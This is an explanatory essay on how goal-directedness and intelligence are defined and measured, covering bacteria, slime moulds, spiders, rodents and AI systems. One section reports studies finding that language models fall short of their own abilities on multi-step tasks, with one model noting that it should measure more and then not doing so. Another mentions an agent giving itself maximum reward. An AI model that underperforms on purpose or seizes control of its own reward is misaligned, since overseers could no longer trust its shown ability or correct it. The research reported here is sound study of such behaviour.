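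Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether looking inside a system can reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained other programs, called probes, to identify a network's task from its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can carry out the same task in so many ways that its goal cannot be recognised inside them.

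This is weak evidence about goals in general. The networks only sorted points into groups, which is barely goal-directed, if at all. The probes also read the networks' weights rather than their activations, the temporary values a network computes as it handles an input. Activations are probably a better place to look for a goal the network is currently pursuing.

Rajcic and Søgaard have a better argument that a goal need not be entirely inside the system. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. Even a perfect reading of its brain would then show only that it was looking for something yellow.

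They expect some researchers to reply that goal-directedness is elusive in theory but that measures of it are still useful. They would accept this reply, which is much like the milder conclusion about projection, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions fit. They themselves suggest putting AI systems in realistic simulations and observing features such as persistence, without trying to identify a goal. They admit that critics could object to this too, because people may come to use AI systems in ways that today's simulations don't include.

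A measure can depend on the observer's choices without being merely subjective. A train moves at 100 km/h relative to the track and 0 km/h relative to a passenger's seat, and both are facts about the train. Similarly, how well "get the cheese" predicts a mouse's behaviour is a fact about the mouse, once someone specifies the goal, the possible actions and the alternative explanation. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the measure doesn't single out one goal as the mouse's real goal.

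### Unable or not trying?

A tower of blocks may be too short because the builder can't measure the blocks properly or because the builder didn't bother to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations for language models, AI systems that work by producing text. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

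goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model must choose two blocks to build the tallest tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Choosing two of five blocks at random gives an average tower height of 15 cm. Suppose two models are equally effective, both building towers that average 16 cm. If the first could have averaged 17 cm by using its full ability, it scores (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5. If the second measures so badly that 16 cm is the best it can average, it scores 1 because it is already using its full ability.

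To estimate full ability, the researchers gave each model the parts of the task separately. For example, they asked it only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random mistakes and irrelevant Wikipedia text added.

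The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more.

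A model's goal-directedness often didn't match its results. In a task that required planning and building, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. Two versions of GPT-4 were nearly perfect at building when given only that task, but did no better than the others on the larger task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks. One model did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its full ability.

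The method assumes that a model uses more of its ability on the small tasks than on the large one. If it falls equally short of its ability on both, the researchers will underestimate that ability and the model's score will be too high. A low score shows only that a model isn't fully directed towards the goal in its instructions. The model may be pursuing another goal, such as giving a short answer, which developers often train models to do. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that adjusting for ability could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole. But for each object, random behaviour and full ability give the same result, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

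Some researchers still don't separate ability from direction. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of definitions and tests, Lassiter and Bent (2026) treat goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. By that definition, a model that tries hard and fails is less goal-directed than one that succeeds easily.

### Mistaken about the map

A system can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate to a goal square on a grid shown in full as text. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

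The researchers trained a probe to work out from the model's activations what the model took each square to contain. The resulting map was right about 70% of the time. It was vague about walls, but on average it put the goal less than two squares from its true position. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the model's map. Some would match by chance, since there are only four possible moves and more than one may be right. Even so, a good share of the model's failures may have come from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal.

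When Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only those moves might reasonably conclude that the model wanted the key.

The map shows that activations can contain information about a goal's location, which Rajcic and Søgaard's probes of weights could not have revealed. But a person can know where the post office is without wanting to go there, so the goal's presence on the map doesn't show that the model is trying to reach it. A better test is to change the map inside the model and see whether the model heads for the new location. When Arghal and colleagues altered activations in a single layer, at positions like those the probe had read, the model's moves didn't change. The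 moves changed only when the researchers altered activations in every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model chose its move.

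## Whether goal pursuit in living things is a form of intelligence

Researchers know most of the proteins that steer the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* towards food, and what each does, whereas they struggle to tell which part of a language model steers it towards a goal. If swimming towards food counts as pursuing a goal, the bacterium shows how little that takes. Slime moulds, spiders, rats and mice find food in more complicated ways, and biologists disagree about which of these creatures are intelligent.

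### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* swims in roughly straight runs that last about a second on average. Between runs it tumbles on the spot and sets off again in a random direction, so it can't turn directly towards food. But it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. Runs that happen to take it towards the source therefore last longer, and over many runs it drifts towards the source, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis.

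To detect a rise, the bacterium has to compare the present with the recent past. It does this with receptors on its surface and with methyl groups, small chemical tags that enzymes attach to the receptors:

1. Molecules of the attractive chemical bind to the receptors and make them less active.
2. Less active receptors trigger fewer tumbles, so the bacterium keeps going straight.
3. Over the next few minutes, one enzyme adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active again.
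4. A second enzyme removes methyl groups, but only from active receptors. The two enzymes balance when activity is back at its usual level.

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, built a mathematical model of this process. Let a be the receptors' activity, a₀ its usual level, m the average number of methyl groups on a receptor, and k a constant. When a is close to a₀, the model comes down to:

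dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

The equation doesn't include the concentration of the chemical. The number of methyl groups stops changing only when a equals a₀, so activity returns to a₀ whatever the background concentration. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that activity is m minus the effect of the chemical, and that a₀ is 0.5. If the effect jumps from 0 to 0.3, activity falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the bacterium tumbles less. Methyl groups then build up until m has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, which returns activity to 0.5.

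Engineers call this integral feedback, because m adds up all the past differences between a and a₀. According to *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025), the bacterium stores this running total in the methyl groups. The heater with its thermostat set to 20°C kept no such total and responded only to the present gap, so the room settled at 18°C. A suitable heater with integral feedback would keep increasing its output until the room reached 20°C.

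Barkai and Leibler found that exact adaptation doesn't depend on finely adjusted chemistry. When they randomly doubled or halved every rate and concentration in the model, over 80% of the altered versions still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Alon, Surette and colleagues then changed the amounts of the proteins in real bacteria. The resting tumbling rate and the time the bacteria took to adapt varied widely, but the precision of their adaptation did not. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues argued that any system that adapts this precisely and robustly must contain some form of integral feedback.

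*E. coli* has the plasticity and persistence that behavioural definitions of a goal require. But a₀ is a level of receptor activity, not the amount of food or its location. The methyl groups record recent conditions, and nothing in the cell represents the destination.

The bacterium's pursuit of a chemical also does not depend on whether the chemical is useful to it. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that some chemicals attract *E. coli* although it can hardly metabolise them, while others that it metabolises readily do not.

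### A slime mould in a maze

*Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould, is a single cell with millions of nuclei that can grow larger than a sheet of A4 paper. In 2000 a team led by the biophysicist Toshiyuki Nakagaki let one fill every corridor of a small maze and then put food at two points. The slime mould withdrew from the dead ends and then from the longer routes. After about eight hours, a single thick tube connected the two food sources.

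The path through the maze divided in two places, giving four routes. At the first, one branch was about 22% shorter than the other, and the slime moulds always chose the shorter one. At the second, the branches were almost equally long, and the slime moulds used each about as often. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023), the team concluded that "cellular materials can show a primitive intelligence".

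A rat in a maze has to find a way through, whereas this slime mould already filled the maze and only had to shrink. *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001) suggested that a simple mechanism based on interacting rhythms within the cell might explain the result. Rhythmic contractions push fluid back and forth through the slime mould's tubes, which thicken if they carry a lot of fluid and wither if they carry little.

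Tero and colleagues (2010), in *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, expressed this in two equations. Q is the flow through a tube of length L, p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at its ends, and D measures how easily fluid passes through it:

Q = D(p₁ − p₂) ÷ L

dD/dt = f(|Q|) − D

The function f increases with the flow but levels off. If two equally thick tubes join the same two points and one is 22% shorter, it carries about 28% more fluid. The shorter tube therefore grows thicker, which lets it carry still more. When the feedback is strong enough, the longer tube disappears. No part of the cell has to measure or compare the two routes.

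Tero and colleagues also gave slime moulds a harder problem. They arranged 36 pieces of food to match the positions of cities around Tokyo, placed a slime mould at Tokyo's position, and compared the network it had built after about a day with the region's railways. The table gives length and distance relative to the shortest network that could connect all the cities.

| Measure | Railways | Slime mould |
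|---|---|---|
| Total length | About 1.8 | 1.75 on average |
| Average distance between two cities | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance that one broken link cuts off part of the network | 4% | 20% on average, or 14% when bright light kept the slime mould off mountains and water |

The shortest possible network would use the least material, but any broken link would cut it in two. The slime moulds' networks were nearly twice as long but much more robust, and they gave more direct routes between cities. In this respect they resembled the railways engineers had planned, although the slime moulds' networks formed without any planning.

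The result is impressive, but the comparison depends on what the researchers chose to measure. Dębińska (2026) argues in *Model organism as boundary object* that people can compare slime moulds with transport systems only after using analogy, metaphor and equivocation to turn both into abstract networks. A good network is also weak evidence that whatever built it is intelligent, because a simulation of fluid in pipes can produce one too. Tero and colleagues' simulation did little more than repeat the two equations, but for their length, its networks resisted single breaks better than either the railways or the slime moulds' networks.

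Reid points out that maze experiments haven't tested whether slime moulds learn, because researchers never give the same individual the same maze twice. Other experiments come closer to testing this. In one, researchers exposed slime moulds to cold, dry air three times at regular intervals, and each time the slime moulds slowed down. They slowed down again when the fourth exposure was due, even though it never came. In another, slime moulds had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food. Over five days they became less reluctant to cross, but they remained reluctant when the bridge contained caffeine instead. They had therefore got used to quinine in particular, and weren't just tired or less sensitive to everything.

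Becoming used to something is a very simple form of learning, but it is uncertain how slime moulds do it. A later study suggested that the cell absorbs salt, a repellent, and that the absorbed salt acts as a memory. But a different team found that repeated exposure to salt made slime moulds avoid it more.

Slime moulds can also store information outside their bodies by leaving a trail of slime, which they usually avoid when they find it again. This helps them escape from a U-shaped trap with food on the far side. But in mazes with long dead ends, avoiding slime keeps them from going back quickly after a wrong turn. This is good evidence that slime moulds follow a rule about trails and don't work out where the exit is.

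### A spider that seems to plan

The spider *Portia* is a harder case, because its detours look planned. In 1999 Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew studied where *Portia* looked before it chose between two routes, one of which had a gap. Their results suggested that its gaze follows horizontal features and turns back where they end. The spider therefore looks longer at the unbroken route and then takes it.

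Okasha concludes that explaining the detour by beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic and would make it harder to understand. A biologist satisfied with "it worked out how to reach the prey" would have no reason to look for a rule about horizontal lines.

The rule may not explain all of *Portia*'s detours. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species of spider-eating spiders, including several kinds of *Portia*. Each spider stood on a tower surrounded by water and could see two boxes, one containing prey. To reach either box, it had to climb down, lose sight of the prey and take one of two walkways. Sometimes it had to pass the start of the wrong walkway first. All 15 species chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one, and Cross and Jackson concluded that the spiders had planned ahead.

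The spiders had to retain something about which box held the prey, so a rule that responds only to the lines in view at each moment doesn't easily explain this result. But they might have retained a direction rather than a plan. Researchers could test this by blocking the chosen walkway halfway along and seeing whether the spider switches to another one that leads to the prey but starts in a different direction.

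### When a rat stops pressing the lever

Researchers have a sharper test for rats. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then gave some of the rats the same pellets away from the lever, followed by an injection that made them ill. When these rats next had access to the lever, they pressed it less than rats whose illness had not been paired with the pellets.

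The lever delivered no pellets during the final test, because otherwise the rats could have tasted them and learned on the spot that pressing now had an unpleasant result. Instead, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that the lever produced pellets and that the pellets were bad. An animal that only repeats whatever has been rewarded would keep pressing, since pressing had never made it ill.

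In 1982 Adams found that a rat's lever pressing can be goal-directed at first and become a habit with practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing.

Okasha sets out the two criteria that Dickinson uses to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits:

- By the goal criterion, an action must be sensitive to whether the animal currently has its outcome as a goal. Rats that keep pressing for pellets that made them ill fail this test.
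- By the instrumental criterion, the action must be sensitive to whether it causes the outcome. If the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this.

The instrumental criterion excludes some behaviour that looks purposeful. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a food cup that moved away twice as fast as they approached it, and came towards them twice as fast as they walked away. A chick had to walk away from the food to eat. The chicks kept chasing the cup, which suggests that they approach food because it is food, without registering whether approaching it gets them any.

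Rats do better, because they appear to associate each food with the action that produces it. In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues tested rats that could push a single pole to the left for one food and to the right for another. After eating their fill of one food, the rats made fewer pushes in the direction that had produced it. In the lever experiment, the sight of the lever could simply have reminded the rats of the pellets, and the memory could have made them feel ill and put them off whatever they were doing. The sight of the pole can't explain the 1996 result, because the pole looked the same whichever way the rats pushed.

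Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha agrees with critics such as the philosopher Peter Carruthers that the instrumental criterion is too strict. A creature could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn any new connection between its actions and their results. Hershberger's chicks may have wanted the food and had a fairly accurate idea of where it was, but they couldn't learn that in this runway they had to move away from the food to get it.

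The objection is good if Dickinson's criteria are meant to define goal-directed action, but it matters less if they describe strong evidence for such action. An animal that passes both tests probably connects an outcome with a means, whereas one that fails the second may just be a poor learner.

### Neurons that track progress towards a goal

Behavioural tests like these give only indirect evidence of what goes on in an animal's brain. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (2024), Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues recorded individual neurons while mice pursued a series of goals on a grid of nine locations. Four of the locations gave a reward, but only when visited in a fixed order (A, B, C, D, then A again). The researchers repeatedly moved A, B, C and D to new locations but kept the order the same.

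The mice learned the pattern, not just the individual routes. After enough practice with different layouts, they could go directly from D to A the first time they reached D in a new layout, although they had not yet received a reward for that journey. Trial and error on the new layout can't explain this, so it is good evidence of inference.

Most of the recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex fired at a particular stage of the journey to the next reward. One neuron might fire when the mouse was about halfway there, whether the journey was short or long. Some also fired at a set interval in the sequence after a particular step, such as visiting a certain location. Together they represented the whole sequence, including the steps still to come.

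A bacterium has nothing like the mouse's progress-tracking neurons. Its receptors respond to whether conditions are improving, but not to how much of the journey is left. "Halfway there" makes sense only in relation to an endpoint, so the mouse's neurons are good evidence for the kind of inner state that "requires intellect" refers to on the representation reading. The evidence is not conclusive, because recording a neuron doesn't show what would change if it were silent.

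The mice's behavior suggests intelligence because they used a pattern from old layouts to choose a journey they had never tried in the new one. Tracking progress isn't intelligence by itself, since a satnav can also show that a driver has completed half the journey.

### Who counts as intelligent?

The most restrictive views deny minds even to rats. Okasha cites Donald Davidson, who argued that beliefs and desires require language, and the zoologist John Kennedy, who in 1992 rejected claims about conscious mental states in animals as unsupported anthropomorphism. Another zoologist, David McFarland, went further and held that even human behaviour isn't truly goal-directed, and that natural selection has programmed us to believe it is.

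Others apply words like "intelligence" and "knowledge" to all life. Okasha mentions Anthony Trewavas, a plant scientist who says that plants are literally intelligent, and Dennis Bray, a cell biologist who says that single cells have a kind of knowledge of their surroundings. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* calls the robust adaptation of bacteria an important feature of microbial "intelligence", a word it puts in quotation marks. In *On Having No Head*, the biologists František Baluška and Michael Levin treat the slime mould as a basic example of goal-directed activity, which they find at every level from cells to the shaping of bodies to the behaviour of whole organisms.

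Pamela Lyon and colleagues have turned this approach into a research programme they call "basal cognition". As Reid explains, they think researchers should start with the simplest organisms that show a capacity such as memory, find out how that capacity works, and then move on to more complex organisms. Starting with human abilities and looking for them elsewhere makes it too easy to assume that anything without a brain lacks them.

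Researchers have argued most angrily about plants. In 2007, 36 plant scientists published a letter objecting to the new field of "plant neurobiology" on the grounds that plants have no neurons, synapses or brains. This is a good objection to the name, but it doesn't show that plants can't learn. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings could. For three days they exposed them to a breeze from a fan followed by light, and the seedlings then grew as if they were using the breeze to predict where the light would be. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 and found no sign of learning. Gagliano's team replied that Markel had grown the plants under different conditions. Until other laboratories get the result reliably, it is weak support for the claim that plants are intelligent.

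The two sides in the pea dispute disagree about what plants do, but with bacteria they mostly agree on the biology and disagree about what to call it.

### From flexible pursuit to intelligence

People who attribute intelligence to cells often argue that a cell must be intelligent because it pursues a goal flexibly. Whether this follows depends on what "intelligence" means.

Zipoli Caiani (2022), in *Intelligence involves intensionality*, suggests that intelligent behaviour has a purpose and is flexible. Someone who deliberately presses a light switch acts intelligently, unlike someone who leans on it by accident. Someone pouring a drink shows flexibility by adjusting to how full the glass is and ignoring irrelevant features such as the smell. If intelligence requires nothing more, flexible pursuit of a goal is intelligent by definition. Experiments can then show whether *E. coli* is flexible,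 and that would leave nothing more to discover about whether it is intelligent.

A definition this broad includes some strange cases. If following a gradient is enough for intelligence, an oil droplet can have it. In 2010 the chemist István Lagzi and colleagues placed an oil droplet containing a fatty acid in a maze of alkaline liquid, with a source of acid at the exit. The acid spread through the maze, and the droplet moved towards it by the shortest route. Reid describes a slime mould that solved a circular maze in much the same way, by following chemicals that had spread from the food at the centre.

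Defenders of basal cognition can say that a droplet doesn't need anything from the exit, whereas a slime mould needs food to stay alive. That is a good reason to think that only the slime mould has a goal of its own, but not that it is more intelligent, because needing something is different from being clever at finding it. A better reply is that slime moulds can change their behaviour with experience, as they do with quinine. But then they are intelligent because they learn, and flexible pursuit alone is not enough.

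If intelligence instead requires representing an outcome and inferring how to reach it, *E. coli* is a counterexample to the claim that every goal requires intelligence. It reaches food from many starting points and corrects for disturbances, but it doesn't appear to represent that outcome or infer how to reach it. Anyone who thinks that a goal needs a mind could preserve the claim by denying that the bacterium has a goal, but they would then have to deny that one of the best-understood examples of food-seeking in biology is directed at food.

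The more interesting defence is that the bacterium does contain a model. In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved, for a broad class of systems, that a controller that robustly cancels a certain kind of disturbance must contain a model of whatever produces it. Integral feedback perfectly cancels a constant disturbance, and its running total is, in this technical sense, a model of something constant. If Yi and colleagues are right that exact, robust adaptation needs integral feedback, then the bacterium needs a model too.

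The result is surprising, but the model is very limited. It amounts to treating the background as constant, and it represents the disturbance, not the outcome. The bacterium can't use it to compare two ways of reaching food, whereas the mice could use the loop to choose a new journey.

Some philosophers deny that intelligence needs representation. Zipoli Caiani discusses the "radical enactivists" Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who think that early humans could make elaborate stone tools without representations, in the sense of thoughts that are true or false. On their view, working with stone had attuned the toolmakers to its properties, so they responded suitably to each piece. If they are right, *E. coli*'s lack of a representation doesn't show that it lacks intelligence.

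Zipoli Caiani replies that to explain intelligent behaviour we have to say how the agent represents its goal. Oedipus wanted to marry the queen of Thebes but didn't want to marry his mother, although they were the same woman. A theory that mentions only his relationship to that woman can't explain why he married her. The example shows that human intelligence often involves representation, but its implications for simple creatures are less clear. Adler's bacteria don't respond to a chemical's usefulness, so we have no reason to say that they represent it as food. Zipoli Caiani also leaves open whether these representations exist inside the agent. He defends only the need to attribute them, an approach he compares to Dennett's intentional stance.

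On a middle definition, intelligence is the ability to fit means to ends flexibly by learning, inference or modelling. The mice clearly qualify, and so do rats that stop pressing the lever. Slime moulds may qualify to a small degree because of what they learn. *E. coli* barely qualifies, if at all, because its methyl groups adjust its sensitivity to suit recent conditions but don't give it a new way of reaching food. This definition is the most useful for the five cases because it allows experiments to distinguish them.

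### The argument from continuity

Those who find intelligence in cells also argue from evolution, which doesn't depend on flexibility. Human intelligence evolved gradually from simpler abilities, which themselves evolved from the abilities of single cells. It would be surprising if intelligence had appeared suddenly along the way, so perhaps all living things have at least a little.

Okasha uses a more modest version. He argues that if representations cause much of what humans do, there is every reason to allow that they cause some of what other animals do, because we share an evolutionary history and have similar nervous systems. The argument is strong for rats and mice, which have brains much like ours. It is weaker for spiders and hardly applies to slime moulds, which have no nervous system.

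Reid offers evidence that might fill the gap. Slime moulds choosing between two routes respond to the ratio of their lengths, not the difference. Humans, birds and insects judge many quantities the same way, a pattern called Weber's law. Slime moulds also make an irrational choice seen in studies of people. When two options are equally attractive, adding a worse third option can make a slime mould favour one of the original two.

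These similarities are a good reason to study slime moulds alongside animals, but they may show either that brainless organisms share some of our mental abilities or that some patterns we thought of as mental don't need a mind. Evidence from bacteria supports the second reading. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* notes that *E. coli* responds to relative changes in concentration, in line with a version of Weber's law, and the chemistry of its receptors explains this with no need to assume judgement.

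Gradual evolution also doesn't imply that every ancestor had a little of what its descendants have, because an ability that comes in degrees can still be completely absent. Birds evolved by small steps from animals that couldn't fly. Nobody can say exactly which was the first to fly, but their distant ancestors in the sea couldn't fly at all.

Lyon and colleagues could accept this and still object to treating a brain as a requirement. Defining flight by modern feathers would exclude early fliers, whose wings were unlike those of modern birds. Similarly, researchers who look for learning only in neurons may overlook it in a slime mould. This is a good reason to test organisms without brains, though each of them could still fail.

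## Intelligence defined as success in reaching goals

Biologists who disagree about slime moulds are disagreeing about which internal abilities an organism needs to count as intelligent. Many AI researchers ignore the inner workings and define intelligence by results. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Under such a definition, intelligence is a kind of effectiveness, usually across many goals.

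In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and turned what these had in common into a formula. They joke that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

### A score for any agent

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of how much reward it collects in different environments:

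Υ(π) = the sum, over every μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history |
| μ | An environment, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history |
| E | All the environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
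| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's "universal intelligence" |

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The answer is 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that produces the same four numbers and then 58. Because simple environments weigh more, an agent that expects simple patterns will tend to score higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to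 Occam's razor.

Suppose there were only two environments, both adapted from Legg and Hutter's examples. In each, the agent presses a left or right button on every turn. In the switching game, it earns 2^(−k) on turn k if it switches buttons from the previous turn. In the slide game, it starts at the bottom of a playground slide. If it presses left, it rests there and earns only 2^(−k−4). If it presses right, it climbs and earns nothing, but on the next turn it slides down and earns 2^(−k) whichever button it presses.

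Suppose also that the shortest program is 3 bits long for the switching game and 5 bits for the slide, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that presses right, left, right, left and so on earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 in the switching game and 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 on the slide. Its score is 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/3 × 1/32, or about 0.073.

| Agent | Reward in the switching game | Reward on the slide | Score |
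|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates, starting with right | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.073 |
| Presses at random | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.038 |
| Always presses right | 0 | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| Always presses left | 0 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

No agent could do better than the alternating one in either game, yet a clockwork arm could alternate between the buttons too. The alternating agent gets the top score only because there are just two environments. It would get no reward in a third game that rewarded pressing the same button twice. The full measure includes infinitely many environments, so agents that do well in only a narrow range of them score badly. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to score lower than a simple program that records which actions have been rewarded, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

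The scores depend on the programming language, because the length of a program does. If another language described the slide in 3 bits and the switching game in 5, the agent that always presses right would score 0.042 and overtake the random agent, which would score 0.036. Legg and Hutter admit that the choice of language can change the order of agents, though they expect it to matter little for highly intelligent ones. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore presents a way to estimate it.

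A high score doesn't guarantee success on a particular occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player gets the note by answering "yes" and loses it by answering "no". By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will be saying "yes" every time, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. His answer is more effective, but it doesn't make him more intelligent, because intelligence on this measure is average performance across environments.

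### Breaking the circle

Legg and Hutter's definition requires a goal for the agent to pursue. They allow that an agent might be intelligent without one, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* makes motivation one of the four properties that constitute intelligence, along with prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. It also says that motivation requires knowledge of the current state and of a desired future one. If having that knowledge already takes intelligence, then intelligence and motivation each require the other.

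Goals and intelligence can require each other without contradiction, as buying and selling do, but then neither can explain the other. If a goal is whatever an intelligent thing pursues, and intelligence is skill at reaching goals, a biologist can't use these definitions to find out whether a bacterium has either one.

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't presuppose that the agent has goals of its own, because the rewards belong to the environment. Whoever specifies the environment decides what earns a reward, and so sets the standard of success. The agent is only a rule for choosing actions. Legg and Hutter let that rule be anything, including a program that prints the digits of the square root of *e*, which still gets a score even though it ignores its rewards.

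An agent with a very high score must adapt its behaviour to get more reward, because two environments can look identical at first but reward opposite actions, and an agent that ignores its rewards can't do well in both. By most behavioural definitions, an agent that adapts in this way has a goal. Having a goal follows from the high score and isn't part of what "intelligence" means, so the definition isn't circular.

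Legg and Hutter's formula gives a low score to a brilliant agent with no interest in the rewards. They recognise a similar problem in tests on animals, where an animal may fail because it can't solve the task or because it hasn't worked out what the task is. Some measures of goal-directedness try to separate ability from effort, but their formula doesn't.

Saying that an environment contains rewards is also odd. Legg and Hutter concede that a reward is strictly an interpretation of the environment's state, and that rewards for particular agents are not part of the universe itself. In people the interpretation is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. But if agents controlled their own rewards, the perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward all the time, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate model would put a separate goal system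 between the agent and the environment.

### Can a stupid agent have any goal?

Defining goals without mentioning intelligence also avoids the circularity. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong informally counts an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, which is a version of plasticity. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals.

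Armstrong defends a restricted form of the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012. Bostrom's thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Both philosophers were mainly interested in very intelligent machines, which on this view need not have good goals. But the thesis also implies that very stupid agents could have nearly any goal.

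The word "nearly" matters more for stupid agents. Armstrong excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. Whether a goal is too complex depends on the agent. A thermostat can't have the goal of making the tax system fairer, because it has no way to store that goal or to detect whether a change makes the system fairer.

The thesis also leaves open whether having a goal requires a little intelligence, since it concerns agents and doesn't specify how unintelligent an agent can be. Armstrong assumes the thesis holds at lower levels of intelligence because an agent can always be made stupider. But by his definition, an agent made stupider could lose its goal. Suppose an ice-cream maker becomes so stupid that it succeeds only when someone has already put the cream, the sugar and a freezer in front of it. It no longer reaches the outcome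 from very different starting positions, so it no longer clearly has the goal.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that could pass the Turing test, though he thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person or a computer. Block's machine contains an enormous table that lists a sensible reply for every way the conversation could have gone so far, and the machine finds the matching entry and prints it.

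The machine can even seem to learn. If the judge says her dog is called Rex, the machine can ask about Rex ten minutes later, because the table has separate entries for conversations in which she gave the dog another name. But the machine has not inferred anything or formed any idea of the dog.

Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would count as intelligent if it scored high enough, and say they "simply do not care" how an agent gets its results. A finite table can get arbitrarily close to the highest possible score under their formula, because the rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, so very little reward remains after enough turns, and environments with very long programs have very little weight. Their attitude is reasonable for an engineer who wants a machine that works, but as a reply to Block it only repeats the definition he was attacking.

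One objection is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge could choose from only 1,000 messages at each turn, a 30-turn conversation would require about 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the table is still a counterexample to the claim that intelligence is nothing more than success, because that claim implies the table would be intelligent if it existed. The storage limit does help show that success is good evidence of intelligence. Any real machine that passes a long and varied test has far too little storage for a complete table, so it must rely on something more general than stored answers. Legg and Hutter mention the computer scientist David Dowe's proposal to account for this in the Turing test by requiring a compressed representation of the subject.

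People have built such tables for narrower tasks. Chess "tablebases" cover every position with up to seven pieces, and a computer that looks up its moves in one plays those positions perfectly, which no grandmaster can do. Looking up a move takes no intelligence, so a machine can be more effective than any human at a task that people need intelligence to do well.

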